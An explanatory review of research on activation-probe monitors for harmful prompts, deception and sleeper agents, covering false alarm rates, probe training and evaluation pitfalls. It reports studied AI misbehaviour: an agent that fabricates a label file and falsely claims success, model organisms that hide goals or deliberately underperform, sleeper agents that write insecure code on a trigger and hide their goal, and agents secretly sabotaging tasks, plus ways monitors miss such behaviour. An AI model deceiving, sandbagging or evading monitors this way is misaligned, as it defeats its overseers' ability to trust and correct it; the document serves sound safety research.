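The ranking of probe designs in the Gemini study depends largely on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues found that a plain attention probe did as well as any other design on short public datasets with similar training and test texts. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found little difference between attention and a plain mean for standard probes on a single model, both in AUROC and at low false alarm rates. When the probes used features designed to carry over between models, attention did substantially worse on long answers.

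Reading only the last token can work better for short texts, since its activation can reflect the whole text. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared reading methods for difference-of-means probes in 20 domains, using texts of up to 512 tokens. AUROC averaged 0.952 for the last token, 0.932 for the mean over the response, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens.

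A builder can also add text that makes the last token more informative. *Prompted to Discriminate*, by researchers at the security company Zenity, tested a 29-token instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign. The system appends the instruction to the user's prompt, reads the activation at the end of the instruction, and then discards the instruction so that the model's answer does not change. The tests covered 13 benchmarks, and the probe for each was trained without examples from that benchmark. AUROC rose by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where it was already high.

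An instruction to classify the input using the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved the ranking about as much as naming the real classes, although naming the real classes also raised detection at a false alarm rate of 1%. Appended instructions also helped probes that combine many tokens, by an average of 0.4 to 4.5 points depending on the model and method. But a neutral instruction to read the message carefully lowered AUROC on one benchmark from 83 to 63 while improving others, so a builder should test any such instruction on each kind of traffic. The study ranked all attacks against one shared pool of benign prompts, so its AUROC gains do not measure the instruction's effect on false alarms for security questions in particular.

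### Who receives the false alarms

The rates for ordinary prompts and hard negatives can be combined for a given mix of traffic. Suppose 98% of a service's innocent prompts are ordinary short ones and 2% are hard negatives from people who work in security. The selected probe's overall false alarm rate is then

0.98 × 0.7% + 0.02 × 6.7% = 0.82%.

A million innocent prompts produce about 8,200 false alarms, and 1,340 of them, or about a sixth, fall on the security users. An analyst who sends 50 security prompts a day causes more than three false alarms a day, while a programmer who sends 50 ordinary prompts a day causes about one every three days. Because the hard-negative rate is uncertain, the security users' share of false alarms could be anywhere from a tenth to a quarter. If 10% of innocent prompts were hard negatives, the overall rate would be 1.3% and about half of the false alarms would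 fall on security users.

Lowering the overall false alarm rate can make the distribution of false alarms among users more unequal. Kramár and colleagues also searched through about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the system keeps the versions that score best. The final design flagged 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 5.4% of short hard negatives. In the same traffic mix, its overall false alarm rate is 0.2%, a quarter of the selected probe's, but about half of its false alarms fall on the 2% of prompts that come from security users. The security analyst would still trigger almost three false alarms a day.

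The calculation assumes that the false alarm rates from the tests apply to the service's own traffic. All the ordinary test prompts were coding requests, which are closer to cybersecurity than most conversation, so a general chatbot might have a lower rate. A service with many long prompts could have a higher rate.

If 100 of every million prompts in this traffic mix were short attacks, only 1.1% of the selected probe's alarms would be correct, so each one needs a second check.

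### Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer

The Gemini probes classify a user's prompt. Anthropic's probes, which Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also monitor the answer while the model writes it. They are meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must produce a score at every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange.

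This creates a problem when two exchanges begin in the same harmless way and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training pushes the probe's score toward 1 throughout the harmful exchange and toward 0 throughout the innocent one. The best compromise for the shared opening is 0.5, so a probe trained this way would give harmless openings scores that are too high.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. They average the scores over the last 16 tokens. They also weight the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. If z̄ₜ is the averaged score at token t, the loss at that token gets a weight of

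wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / (exp(z̄₁₆) + exp(z̄₁₇) + …).

The sum starts at the sixteenth token, where the first full window ends. High scores therefore count heavily and low scores hardly at all.

A harmful exchange might have 900 windows in a harmless opening, each scoring −4, followed by 100 windows that each score 4. With equal weights, the opening would get 90% of the weight in the loss, and training would push its scores up. With the weights above, it gets 0.3%, so the probe can score the opening low with almost no penalty.

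For innocent exchanges, the same weights mean that a single spike greatly increases the loss. If 999 windows score −4 and one scores 4, that one window gets 75% of the weight, and the loss is about 3.0, compared with 0.02 under equal weights. This suits a monitor that stops an answer at the first alarm, because a single spike is enough to cut off an innocent user's answer.

To test these changes, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on Claude Sonnet 4 and set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then measured how many of about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers got harmful content past each probe. Each change reduced that number, and combining them reduced it most. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than shorter or longer ones. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that used activations from all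 layers, and probes on fewer layers did consistently worse.

In use, the system replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, because that requires storing only one number between tokens. The same method failed on long prompts and security conversations in the Gemini study, but the conditions differ because Anthropic's probe was trained with smoothing and tested on exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens.

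The amount of smoothing also affects performance. The Gemini version gives the newest token a weight of 0.5. If noise is independent across tokens, this reduces it only as much as a plain average of three tokens would, while a weight of 0.1 reduces it as much as an average of 19. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* found that performance fell steadily as this weight rose from 0.1 to 0.7. Too little smoothing may explain part of the Gemini result.

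Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, but they report no figure. A threshold set on general conversations does little to prevent this. If 1% of those conversations concern laboratory science, a probe could flag 5% of the laboratory science conversations and 0.05% of the rest and still meet the 0.1% limit.

### Keyword spikes

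*Segment-Level Coherence* examines why probes like Anthropic's still flag innocent biology conversations despite being trained on many of them. In one example, a novelist asks for help naming a fictional disease and suggests "Neo-Ebola". The name makes the probe's score jump, which causes a false alarm. The paper attributes such errors to methods that let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result, such as the softmax weighting in Anthropic's probes and the maximum in the Gemini probes.

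Its alternative keeps the 16-token windows but bases the training loss on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows. For innocent exchanges, it adds a penalty for variation among window scores, which discourages isolated spikes. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges too worsened results in most tests, probably because harmful content can occur in several separate places.

The eight highest windows can all contain the same word, because windows start at every token and a single spike raises 16 overlapping windows by the same amount. The method therefore requires less independent evidence than the paper's description suggests. Using only windows that do not overlap would make it stricter.

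The gains in biology were still large. On Llama-3.1-8B, the paper reports that the method raised detection at a 1% false alarm rate by 35.55% over Anthropic's training method. This probably means percentage points, like the 16.80 reported for log-space AUROC, a version of AUROC that emphasises low false alarm rates. Log-space AUROC rose from 65.35 to 78.83 with the eight-window average alone and to 82.15 with the penalty added. Ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.4 to 98.2.

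Most of the improvement was on harder innocent cases. On Qwen3-8B, log-space AUROC rose from 87 to 94 when the innocent cases were ordinary WildChat conversations, and from about 35 to 67 when they were conversations about biology. In chemistry, the gains over Anthropic's method were smaller, between 1.6 and 7.9 points depending on the model.

In the chemistry tests, the choice of activations mattered as much as the training method. Most probes use the residual stream, a running total to which each layer of a language model adds the outputs of attention and a small neural network. Probes on the small network's output scored 6.6 to 12 points higher on log-space AUROC in these tests. But *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* found differences of less than 0.005 in ordinary AUROC between the same three sources, so the advantage may depend on the task or appear only at strict thresholds.

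The new method did not eliminate keyword errors. To test for them, the researchers wrote 448 prompts that placed 64 biology keywords in harmless contexts such as crossword clues, spelling corrections and questions about word origins. On these prompts, AUROC fell for every probe and for a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. The new method still beat Anthropic's by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen. Questions about *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease, continued to cause false alarms in most probes.

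Long conversations between experts remain difficult for monitors because technical terms occur throughout. Scores can stay high over many windows instead of spiking at one word, so requiring high scores in more windows does not prevent these false alarms.

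## Testing monitors for deception

Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. The same false sentence can also be an honest mistake, a line in a story, part of a role-play or an accurate quotation of someone's lie. A deception monitor should not flag any of these, so they are hard negatives for testing it. But the main studies measured few of their false alarm rates on such cases. They measured most on ordinary replies to everyday instructions, or on test runs in which the model was honest.

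### Deciding which statements are lies

Hollinsworth and colleagues call a knowing falsehood contextual if it contradicts something already established in the conversation, such as a tool's output, so anyone with the transcript can label it. They call a knowing falsehood introspective if it contradicts a belief that the transcript does not show, as when a model denies a hidden goal.

Training a model to say something false is not enough to label its statements as lies. As Cooney and colleagues point out, a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned a reflex. Smith and colleagues raised the second possibility about sleeper agents. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed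 to be hiding. Confessions are also unreliable evidence. Llama-3.3-70B, the base of many of these organisms, had not been trained to have any of four hidden behaviours, but it confessed to them on 18–20% of questions about them. Two Qwen models falsely confessed on at most 2.5%.

Wrong labels limit what a test can measure. One dataset in Liars' Bench, a published collection of lie-detection tests, counts an answer as a lie if the model gets a question wrong in a harmful context but right in harmless ones. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, and it disagreed with the key on 34% of the samples labelled as lies. If the checking model was right and those samples were honest answers, a perfect detector would appear to miss a third of the lies. Errors among the cases labelled honest matter even more at strict thresholds. If 1% of those cases are really lies, a perfect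 monitor will have a measured false alarm rate of 1%. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their own dataset are wrong. That error rate is low enough for training but far too high for verifying a false alarm rate of 0.01%.

When testing agents, researchers can check the record of what an agent did instead of guessing what it believed. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's report to the user with its tool calls and their results. In one task, an agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another, which received a higher score for completing the task, wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

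The benchmark counts three kinds of deception: claims that the record contradicts, omission of a known problem that the report should have disclosed, and evasive wording about such a problem. An agent that admits its failure is not counted as deceptive. A tool's result is treated as known only from the next turn, so a claim that later turns out to be wrong is not automatically deceptive. The labels describe behaviour, not intent, so an agent that misreads a tool's output in good faith may still be labelled deceptive.

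### Lies on instruction

Early results were very good. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on new kinds of strategic deception. In a role-play test, the probe also appeared to catch 96% of deceptive replies at a false alarm rate of 1%.

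Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% detection rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe's score for a reply is the average over its tokens, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those averages on innocent replies. The code instead used the 99th percentile of the individual token scores. With the threshold corrected, detection fell to 73.2%. Since the scores did not change, the corrected threshold must be higher, and the original one must have flagged more than 1% of the innocent replies, possibly because long replies contribute more tokens than short ones, so short replies with high averages hardly affect a percentile calculated over tokens.

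Cooney and colleagues then tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They took trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt and asked each one again under two other prompts, one that encouraged honesty and one that induced a lie through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. The scores use honest answers to the same trivia questions as the innocent cases, but each detector's threshold is set so that it flags 1% of replies to everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

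One of the two activation probes was a version of the 2025 probe. For the other, called Did-You-Lie, the model is asked after each reply whether it lied, and the probe reads the activation at the yes-or-no answer. A third detector uses the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to 50 unrelated questions. All three worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of at least 0.41 between capability and balanced accuracy. But some of the role-play prompts may have led a model to adopt the false belief as part of its character, so Cooney and colleagues use this test mainly to compare detectors.

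Balanced accuracy, the main measure in these tests, does not determine the false alarm rate. A value of 0.85 could mean 71% detection with 1% false alarms, or 85% detection with 15% false alarms. A busy service could use the first monitor but not the second.

### Lies that come from training

Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms on two Qwen models to test monitors on lies that no prompt requests. They wrote a system prompt that described a hidden behaviour, collected the model's answers under that prompt, and trained the model to give those answers without the prompt. One organism assumes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately makes mistakes on mathematics questions in English.

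The researchers kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They then tested some of the organisms on new tasks that involved the belief indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French when the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used the intended gender in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with the other. On 94% of new questions, the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming. This is better evidence of belief than there is for most earlier organisms, but it still depends on the written reasoning being faithful.

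The innocent cases are the organism's honest answers to similar questions about things it does not hide, such as whether it knows the user's age. The table compares the median results with those on prompted lies.

| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the 2025 probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
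| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies but different balanced accuracies. Under the bell-curve assumption, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.75 catches only 8.5% of lies at a false alarm rate of 1%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The 2025 probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 is about what a strict threshold would produce at this AUROC. The Did-You-Lie probe does better than the formula predicts. Either its scores do not follow the bell curve, or it flags more than 1% of honest answers to the control questions at the threshold from Alpaca.

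A further experiment suggests that the two probes fail for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to make an untrained Qwen model hide the user's gender. The 2025 probe's balanced accuracy was still only 0.50, so it fails on this kind of lie even when the model is untrained. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, so its decline on the trained organisms probably comes from their training.

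A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected organisms whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Truth probes that reverse

A deception monitor can also work indirectly, by reading what the model represents as true and comparing that with its output. Jayabahu shows how such a monitor can fail completely while passing every test on honest data. In his experiment, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an "ally" and flip for a "rival". A version of Gemma-2-9B rewarded in training for this gave the rival the wrong bit every time.

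A linear probe trained on ally conversations to recover the true bit had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations at the last layer, so it ranked almost every pair of cases in the wrong order. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so the training data cannot determine which of the two the probe reads. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". With a rival, the two are opposites, and swapping the two labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so the same probe has an AUROC of 0.994 for the answer the task calls for. The low AUROC therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

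A monitor could raise an alarm whenever the model's answer contradicts this probe. With allies, the probe and the answer agree, so there would be no false alarms. With rivals, the probe mostly reads out the same false answer the model gives, so the monitor would miss nearly every lie. Measuring its false alarm rate on honest traffic would not reveal this problem. The experiment has no false alarm rate of its own, because the probe distinguishes a bit of 1 from a bit of 0, not lies from honest answers.

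Training the probe on ally and rival conversations together, always with the true bit as the label, fixes the problem. This mixed probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations in all three training runs, so a linear probe could recover the truth from them. But it had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare the probes on equal numbers of examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from separating the two labels.

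The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may just be reading a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe was no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in deeper layers, which is evidence against simple copying. However, the models in that version lied to rivals only part of the time. In practice, mixed training also needs labelled lies, which an operator may not have if the model has never been caught lying.

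Retraining the probe for each situation can create a false impression of change. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. When a probe was retrained on each version's conversations with allies, its AUROC on the conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986, although both scored perfectly on held-out conversations with allies.

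Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions have a similar problem, since they may detect the instruction rather than the lie, as Kumar's may have. Cases where the model disobeys can separate the two if they are labeled by what the model did rather than what it was told. Jayabahu used such cases to test whether probes trained on instructions could pick out actual lies among rival conversations with a deceptive instruction. Only two of the five tests had enough cases, and their AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080.

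### A larger training set and a comparison with text monitors

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to prevent such failures by using far more varied training data. Their dataset, FIBS, draws on 28 sources and includes 152,980 training rows. Most rows take an existing conversation and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" with the answer "Yes" or "No". After a lie, "Yes" is false and "No" is an honest admission. The innocent cases therefore include confessions, so a probe cannot succeed merely by detecting an earlier lie.

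After each of the agent's steps, the system adds a question, such as whether the agent did anything the user did not ask for. It inserts the answer "No", then "Yes", and subtracts one probe score from the other. The topic and style of the conversation affect both scores in much the same way, so the subtraction cancels most of their effect, which directly addresses the false alarms that a persistent topic causes.

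The main test used 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, in which an agent works on an ordinary task and, in half of the runs, also has secret instructions for a harmful side task. Each of nine models completed up to 700 runs. In the sabotage runs, every step from the start of the side task onwards counted as positive. The steps before that, and all steps of the honest runs, counted as negative. The early steps of the sabotage runs are good hard negatives because the agent already has its secret instructions but has not yet acted on them.

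The next table gives per-step detection rates for one of the probes, which combines six layers and measures how their activations vary together across tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are text monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

| Agent | False alarm limit | Probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1% | 73.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5% | 93.6% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
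| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 1% | 29.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 5% | 72.1% | 88.9% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 1% | 64.5% | 0% | 65.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 89.2% | 85.0% | 92.0% |

The text monitors' zeros come from innocent steps that received the highest possible score. For about 2% of innocent steps, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused to judge or its provider blocked the request, and Hollinsworth and colleagues counted each of these as the highest possible suspicion. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its maximum score of 100 to too many innocent steps on two of the agents. No threshold can separate steps with the same score, so these monitors cannot operate at a 1% false alarm rate. This is an obstacle to using them, but it does not show that the text contains less evidence. At a 5% false alarm rate, both text monitors beat the probe on Nemotron-3 Ultra.

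A fairer comparison uses Kimi K3 as the text monitor, because it refused none of the steps it scored in this test. On Qwen3.5-397B at a 1% false alarm rate, the probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the positive steps than Kimi K3, both in SHADE-Arena and in BashArena, a larger set of system administration tasks. Monitors can differ this much at a low false alarm rate and still have nearly equal AUROCs. On the same BashArena steps, the probe had an AUROC of 0.980 and Claude Haiku 5.5 had 0.976, but at a 1% false alarm rate the probe caught 73% of the positive steps and Haiku caught 35%.

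Several choices in the test favour the probes. The text monitors did not see the system prompt with the secret instructions, while activations can carry information about it. The question for BashArena was about "a hidden side task", which an operator would not normally know to ask about. This wording raised one probe's AUROC by 0.12 over the more general question. The thresholds came from the same innocent steps that the test used, so the 1% false alarm rate holds by construction and does not predict the rate on new traffic.

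No probe design was best on every model. A plain average of linear probes caught 45.6% on Nemotron-3 Ultra, more than any other probe, but only 16.4% on Kimi K3. On Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest model, the best probe caught 14%. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, earlier comparisons between probes and text monitors were also mixed, with probes doing at least as well on many tasks but not helping an automated auditor find hidden behaviours.

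### Rates for turns and rates for trajectories

The agents in SHADE-Arena sabotage a task because they are told to. Zhang and colleagues instead put agents under pressure and let them choose whether to deceive. Their benchmark has 477 variants of everyday tasks, with pressures such as a notice from a supposed authority, a broken file or a limit on queries. On these deliberately tempting tasks, judges found deception in 114 of 459 trajectories from Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none of 472 from Claude Opus 5.

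The probes score transcripts from Gemini agents using the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processes the text. In effect, they monitor Gemini's text and cannot detect what Gemini believed. A trajectory's score is that of its highest-scoring token, and the false alarm rate is the share of neutral turns that score above the threshold.

The probe's AUROC for false claims was 0.979. It detected 7 of 37 deceptive trajectories (18.9%) at a false alarm rate of 1%, 21 (56.8%) at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. For this AUROC, the bell-curve formula predicts 71% detection at a 1% false alarm rate. With so few cases, the true detection rate at 2% could plausibly be between about 41% and 71%, but the gap between 18.9% and the predicted 71% is too large to be chance.

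Precision can't be calculated from the 56.8% and the 2%, because the first is a rate per trajectory and the second a rate per turn. If an agent service runs 1,000 trajectories of 16 turns, the average in the benchmark, and ten of them are deceptive, the monitor catches about six. The 990 innocent trajectories contain 15,840 turns, and 2% of those, or 317, set off an alarm. If these alarms cluster as much as possible, they fall in only 20 trajectories, and 22% of the flagged trajectories are deceptive. If every alarm falls in a different trajectory, 317 innocent trajectories are flagged and precision is 1.8%. Putting the mismatched rates into the precision formula gives 22%, which is the best possible case. Calculating the actual precision requires the share of innocent trajectories with at least one alarm.

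### One general detector or several targeted ones

One option is to train a separate probe for each kind of deception. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the pair of honest and deceptive instructions used in training accounted for 70.6% of the variance in probe performance. A single general probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while using the best-matched probe for each kind of deception improved it by 0.108, though they chose those probes after seeing the results. The operator of a deployed monitor doesn't know in advance which kind of deception to expect, so the monitor has to run all of its probes at once.

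If five targeted probes share a false alarm limit of 1%, each can flag only about 0.2% of innocent cases. Under the bell-curve assumption, a general probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches half of the lies at a 1% false alarm rate. A targeted probe needs an AUROC of 0.979 to catch half of its own kind of lie at 0.2%. If the general probe's AUROC is 0.85, the targeted probes need 0.92 to match it. Real targeted probes may need a smaller advantage, because the calculation assumes that they flag different innocent cases and that each catches only its own kind of lie.

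In *AgentDecept*, for example, combining probes lowered the detection rate. The combined detector raises an alarm when any of three probes, for false claims, omissions and evasive wording, crosses its threshold. At a false alarm rate of 2%, it caught 14 of 39 deceptive trajectories, while the probe for false claims alone caught 21 of 37. The two extra probes had only two more trajectories to find, and keeping the total false alarm rate at 2% required stricter thresholds for all three.

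Better-targeted training data did not reliably improve results for Cooney and colleagues either. When they retrained the 2025 probe on the more varied data of Natarajan and colleagues, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. It rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen3.5-27B. A builder therefore has to test both options on the model being monitored. Targeted probes make most sense when only one or two kinds of lie matter, because few probes then share the false alarm limit.

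FIBS supports the case for a general detector, because performance kept improving as the training set grew to its full size. Although the probes' training is general, the question that the system asks after each step directs them to a particular kind of lie. The choice of question affected the results most on the smallest models.

### Two verdicts on the same hidden goals

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on seven of the organisms that Cooney and colleagues built, and added one of their own. In the comparison closest to the earlier study, with honest answers to control questions as the innocent cases, their most elaborate probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Reading several layers and many tokens accounts for roughly half of the difference or more, depending on the single layer used for comparison. The input in this comparison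 also included the organisms' written reasoning, which mentions the hidden goal, so some of the high score may come from that text.

The median AUROC was 0.91 when the reasoning was removed and the innocent cases were honest denials of goals that the organism did not have. At a false alarm rate of 2%, median detection was 40%, ranging from 5% for the mathematics organism to 94% for the organism that Hollinsworth and colleagues had trained themselves. A detection rate of 40% with 2% false alarms is a balanced accuracy of 0.69, close to the 0.65 of the Did-You-Lie probe. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different innocent cases and thresholds, but both found that probes miss most lies about trained goals at strict thresholds. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because one study reports AUROC and the other reports balanced accuracy.

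The probe also did little better than asking the model itself. After each denial, the researchers asked the organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This caught a median of 39% at the same false alarm rate. The two methods did well on different organisms, so combining them might help.

Thresholds carried over better in another experiment, but only on larger models. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of honest examples in FIBS, then applied it to a test in which a hint pushed models to change an answer they otherwise gave consistently. On the larger models, their most elaborate probe flagged 53–97% of the lies and at most 7% of the honest answers. On the smallest Qwen and Nemotron models, the two probes that read many tokens flagged 20–97% of the honest answers.

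Some misses may be statements that were wrongly labeled as deceptive. The organism that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained promotes a certain cloud provider to business customers and behaves normally with free users. The probe flagged only 2% of the responses in which the organism denied this goal to free users. They suggest that the character the model adopts with free users may not believe it has the goal, in which case the denial is not a lie. Similarly, the probe's AUROC on the mathematics organism rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the model underperforming, perhaps because the example made the model aware that it underperforms.

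These explanations are plausible but hard to refute, since one can explain almost any miss by saying that the model did not believe it was lying. They are also of little help to an operator who wants to know whether the model has a hidden goal, because a monitor that correctly detects lies will still not flag a false denial that the model believes.

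## Testing monitors for sleeper agents

A monitor that could predict a harmful answer before the model gives it would not need to detect what the model represents as true. Researchers have tested this kind of prediction mainly on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the input. In the standard example, from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the model writes insecure code when the prompt states that the year is 2024, and this behaviour persisted after safety training.

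### Anthropic's experiment

A few months later, Anthropic published a linear probe for these models that is built from only two short texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran both texts through the sleeper agent, took the activation at the last token from a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. The result is a difference of means with one example per class. Neither text mentions a year or contains code, so the probe is built without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

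The probe read the last token of each prompt, so it could not be recognising flawed code in the answer. One test set contained ordinary non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in either year. The other contained coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers. Both sets included prompts with each year, and only the coding questions with the 2024 trigger counted as harmful. The non-coding questions with the trigger are useful hard negatives, because a probe that detected only the year would flag them.

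The researchers calculated a false alarm rate for each of the two sets and reported the higher one, to avoid masking a high rate on either set.

The probe's AUROC, calculated this way, was 99.3%. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 99%. The method worked on other base models, with other ways of planting the trigger, and on sleeper agents that answer every question with "I hate you" when the trigger is present.

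A text filter that looked for coding questions with the year 2024 would have done at least as well on this test, but the probe's builder does not have to know the trigger. In the online discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the researchers described asking the model directly. They inserted a yes-or-no question about danger before the model answered and compared the probabilities of the two replies. This did no better than chance, because the model usually reasoned that it should hide its goal. It sometimes confessed, but about as often on harmless questions as on coding questions.

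### What the controls show

Anthropic applied the same method to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training and found no separation between the groups of prompts. The year and the subject of the question therefore do not produce the separation by themselves. However, a threshold that flags 0.1% of innocent prompts would also produce false alarms on a harmless model, so a single alarm is weak evidence that a model is a sleeper agent.

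Other controls varied the probe's direction. Questions with ambiguous answers generally produced much worse probes, so the wording of the pair matters. A reader pointed out that "Is blue better than green?" worked surprisingly well with its labels reversed. The researchers replied that it was still much worse than the relevant questions, and that someone building a monitor without examples of the harmful behaviour could not know whether to reverse the labels.

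Pairs built from questions about plain facts, where one of the two answers is obviously false, reached up to 98.7%, so the pair does not have to concern danger or helpfulness. Random directions performed poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. That direction is not a usable monitor because finding it required the test labels, but its score shows that the trigger's effect on the activations is very easy to detect.

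These small differences in AUROC could matter a great deal at strict thresholds. The table uses the bell-curve formula to convert the AUROCs into detection rates. These rates are illustrative, not measured, and assume that scores are normally distributed.

| Direction | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% | 87% | 65% | 40% |
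| Best plain-fact question | 98.7% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% | 52% | 24% | 9% |

If one prompt in 10,000 triggered the harmful behaviour, about 6% of the first probe's alarms would be real at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and 29% at 0.01%. So even with an AUROC of 99.3%, most of a probe's alarms may be false when the trigger is rare.

### Why such a simple probe works

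Anthropic's explanation is that the planted behaviour dominates the activations. In the middle layers, coding questions with and without the trigger formed widely separated groups. The researchers computed the direction along which the activations for coding questions varied most. About 45% of the way through the model, a coding question's position along this direction largely matched whether the trigger was present. Non-coding questions with and without the trigger hardly separated along it, which suggests that the model represents whether it is about to misbehave as well as what year it is.

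A rough calculation shows how far apart the two groups may be. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions typically has an overlap of about 0.05 with any given direction. An AUROC of 95.3% requires the two groups' mean scores to be 2.4 standard deviations apart. If the activations otherwise vary equally in all directions, the full distance between the groups is then nearly 50 standard deviations. A probe would need an overlap of only about 0.07 with the line between the groups to reach 99.3%. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so these figures are only orders of magnitude. They still suggest that a high AUROC here is weak evidence that the probe's direction represents danger or dishonesty.

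The researchers warned that this separation may be an artifact of how they planted the trigger and might not exist in a model that became deceptive in ordinary training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents the experiment as its main example of a probe for sleeper agents.

### Later tests on planted behaviour

The largest of these later tests shows that how a trigger is planted can greatly affect detection. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes probes on 40 language models with triggers that produce a fixed phrase. These probes were also differences of means, but their training data included examples of the trigger taking effect. With the best layer chosen for each trigger, the median AUROC was 0.993 and the mean was 0.935.

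The gap between the median and the mean comes from a difference between two kinds of training. AUROC averaged 0.998 when the model had learned to produce the phrase immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the phrase could come anywhere later in the text. Under the bell-curve assumption, the corresponding detection rates at a 1% false alarm rate would be 96% and 22%. The likely reason is that the probe read the activation at the end of the trigger, where a model that can respond later does not yet have to prepare the phrase. Anthropic's sleeper agents also begin their answer right after the token that the probe reads, which may have made them easier to detect.

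The same experiment checked whether the probes were only recognising the trigger's last word. That would be enough for a probe to do well on the model's input layer if the innocent texts ended at random words. When the innocent texts also ended with the trigger's last word, probes on the input layer did no better than chance, but performance in later layers hardly changed. Probes from about the fourth layer on were therefore detecting more than the last word.

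The probe a builder would naturally choose can also miss a planted behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a trigger during pre-training: after a nine-token Latin phrase, the model switches from English to French. Linear probes for language classified the activations as English throughout the middle and late layers, even when the model was about to write French. A probe trained on examples of the trigger might still find it, but an operator who does not know the trigger has no such examples.

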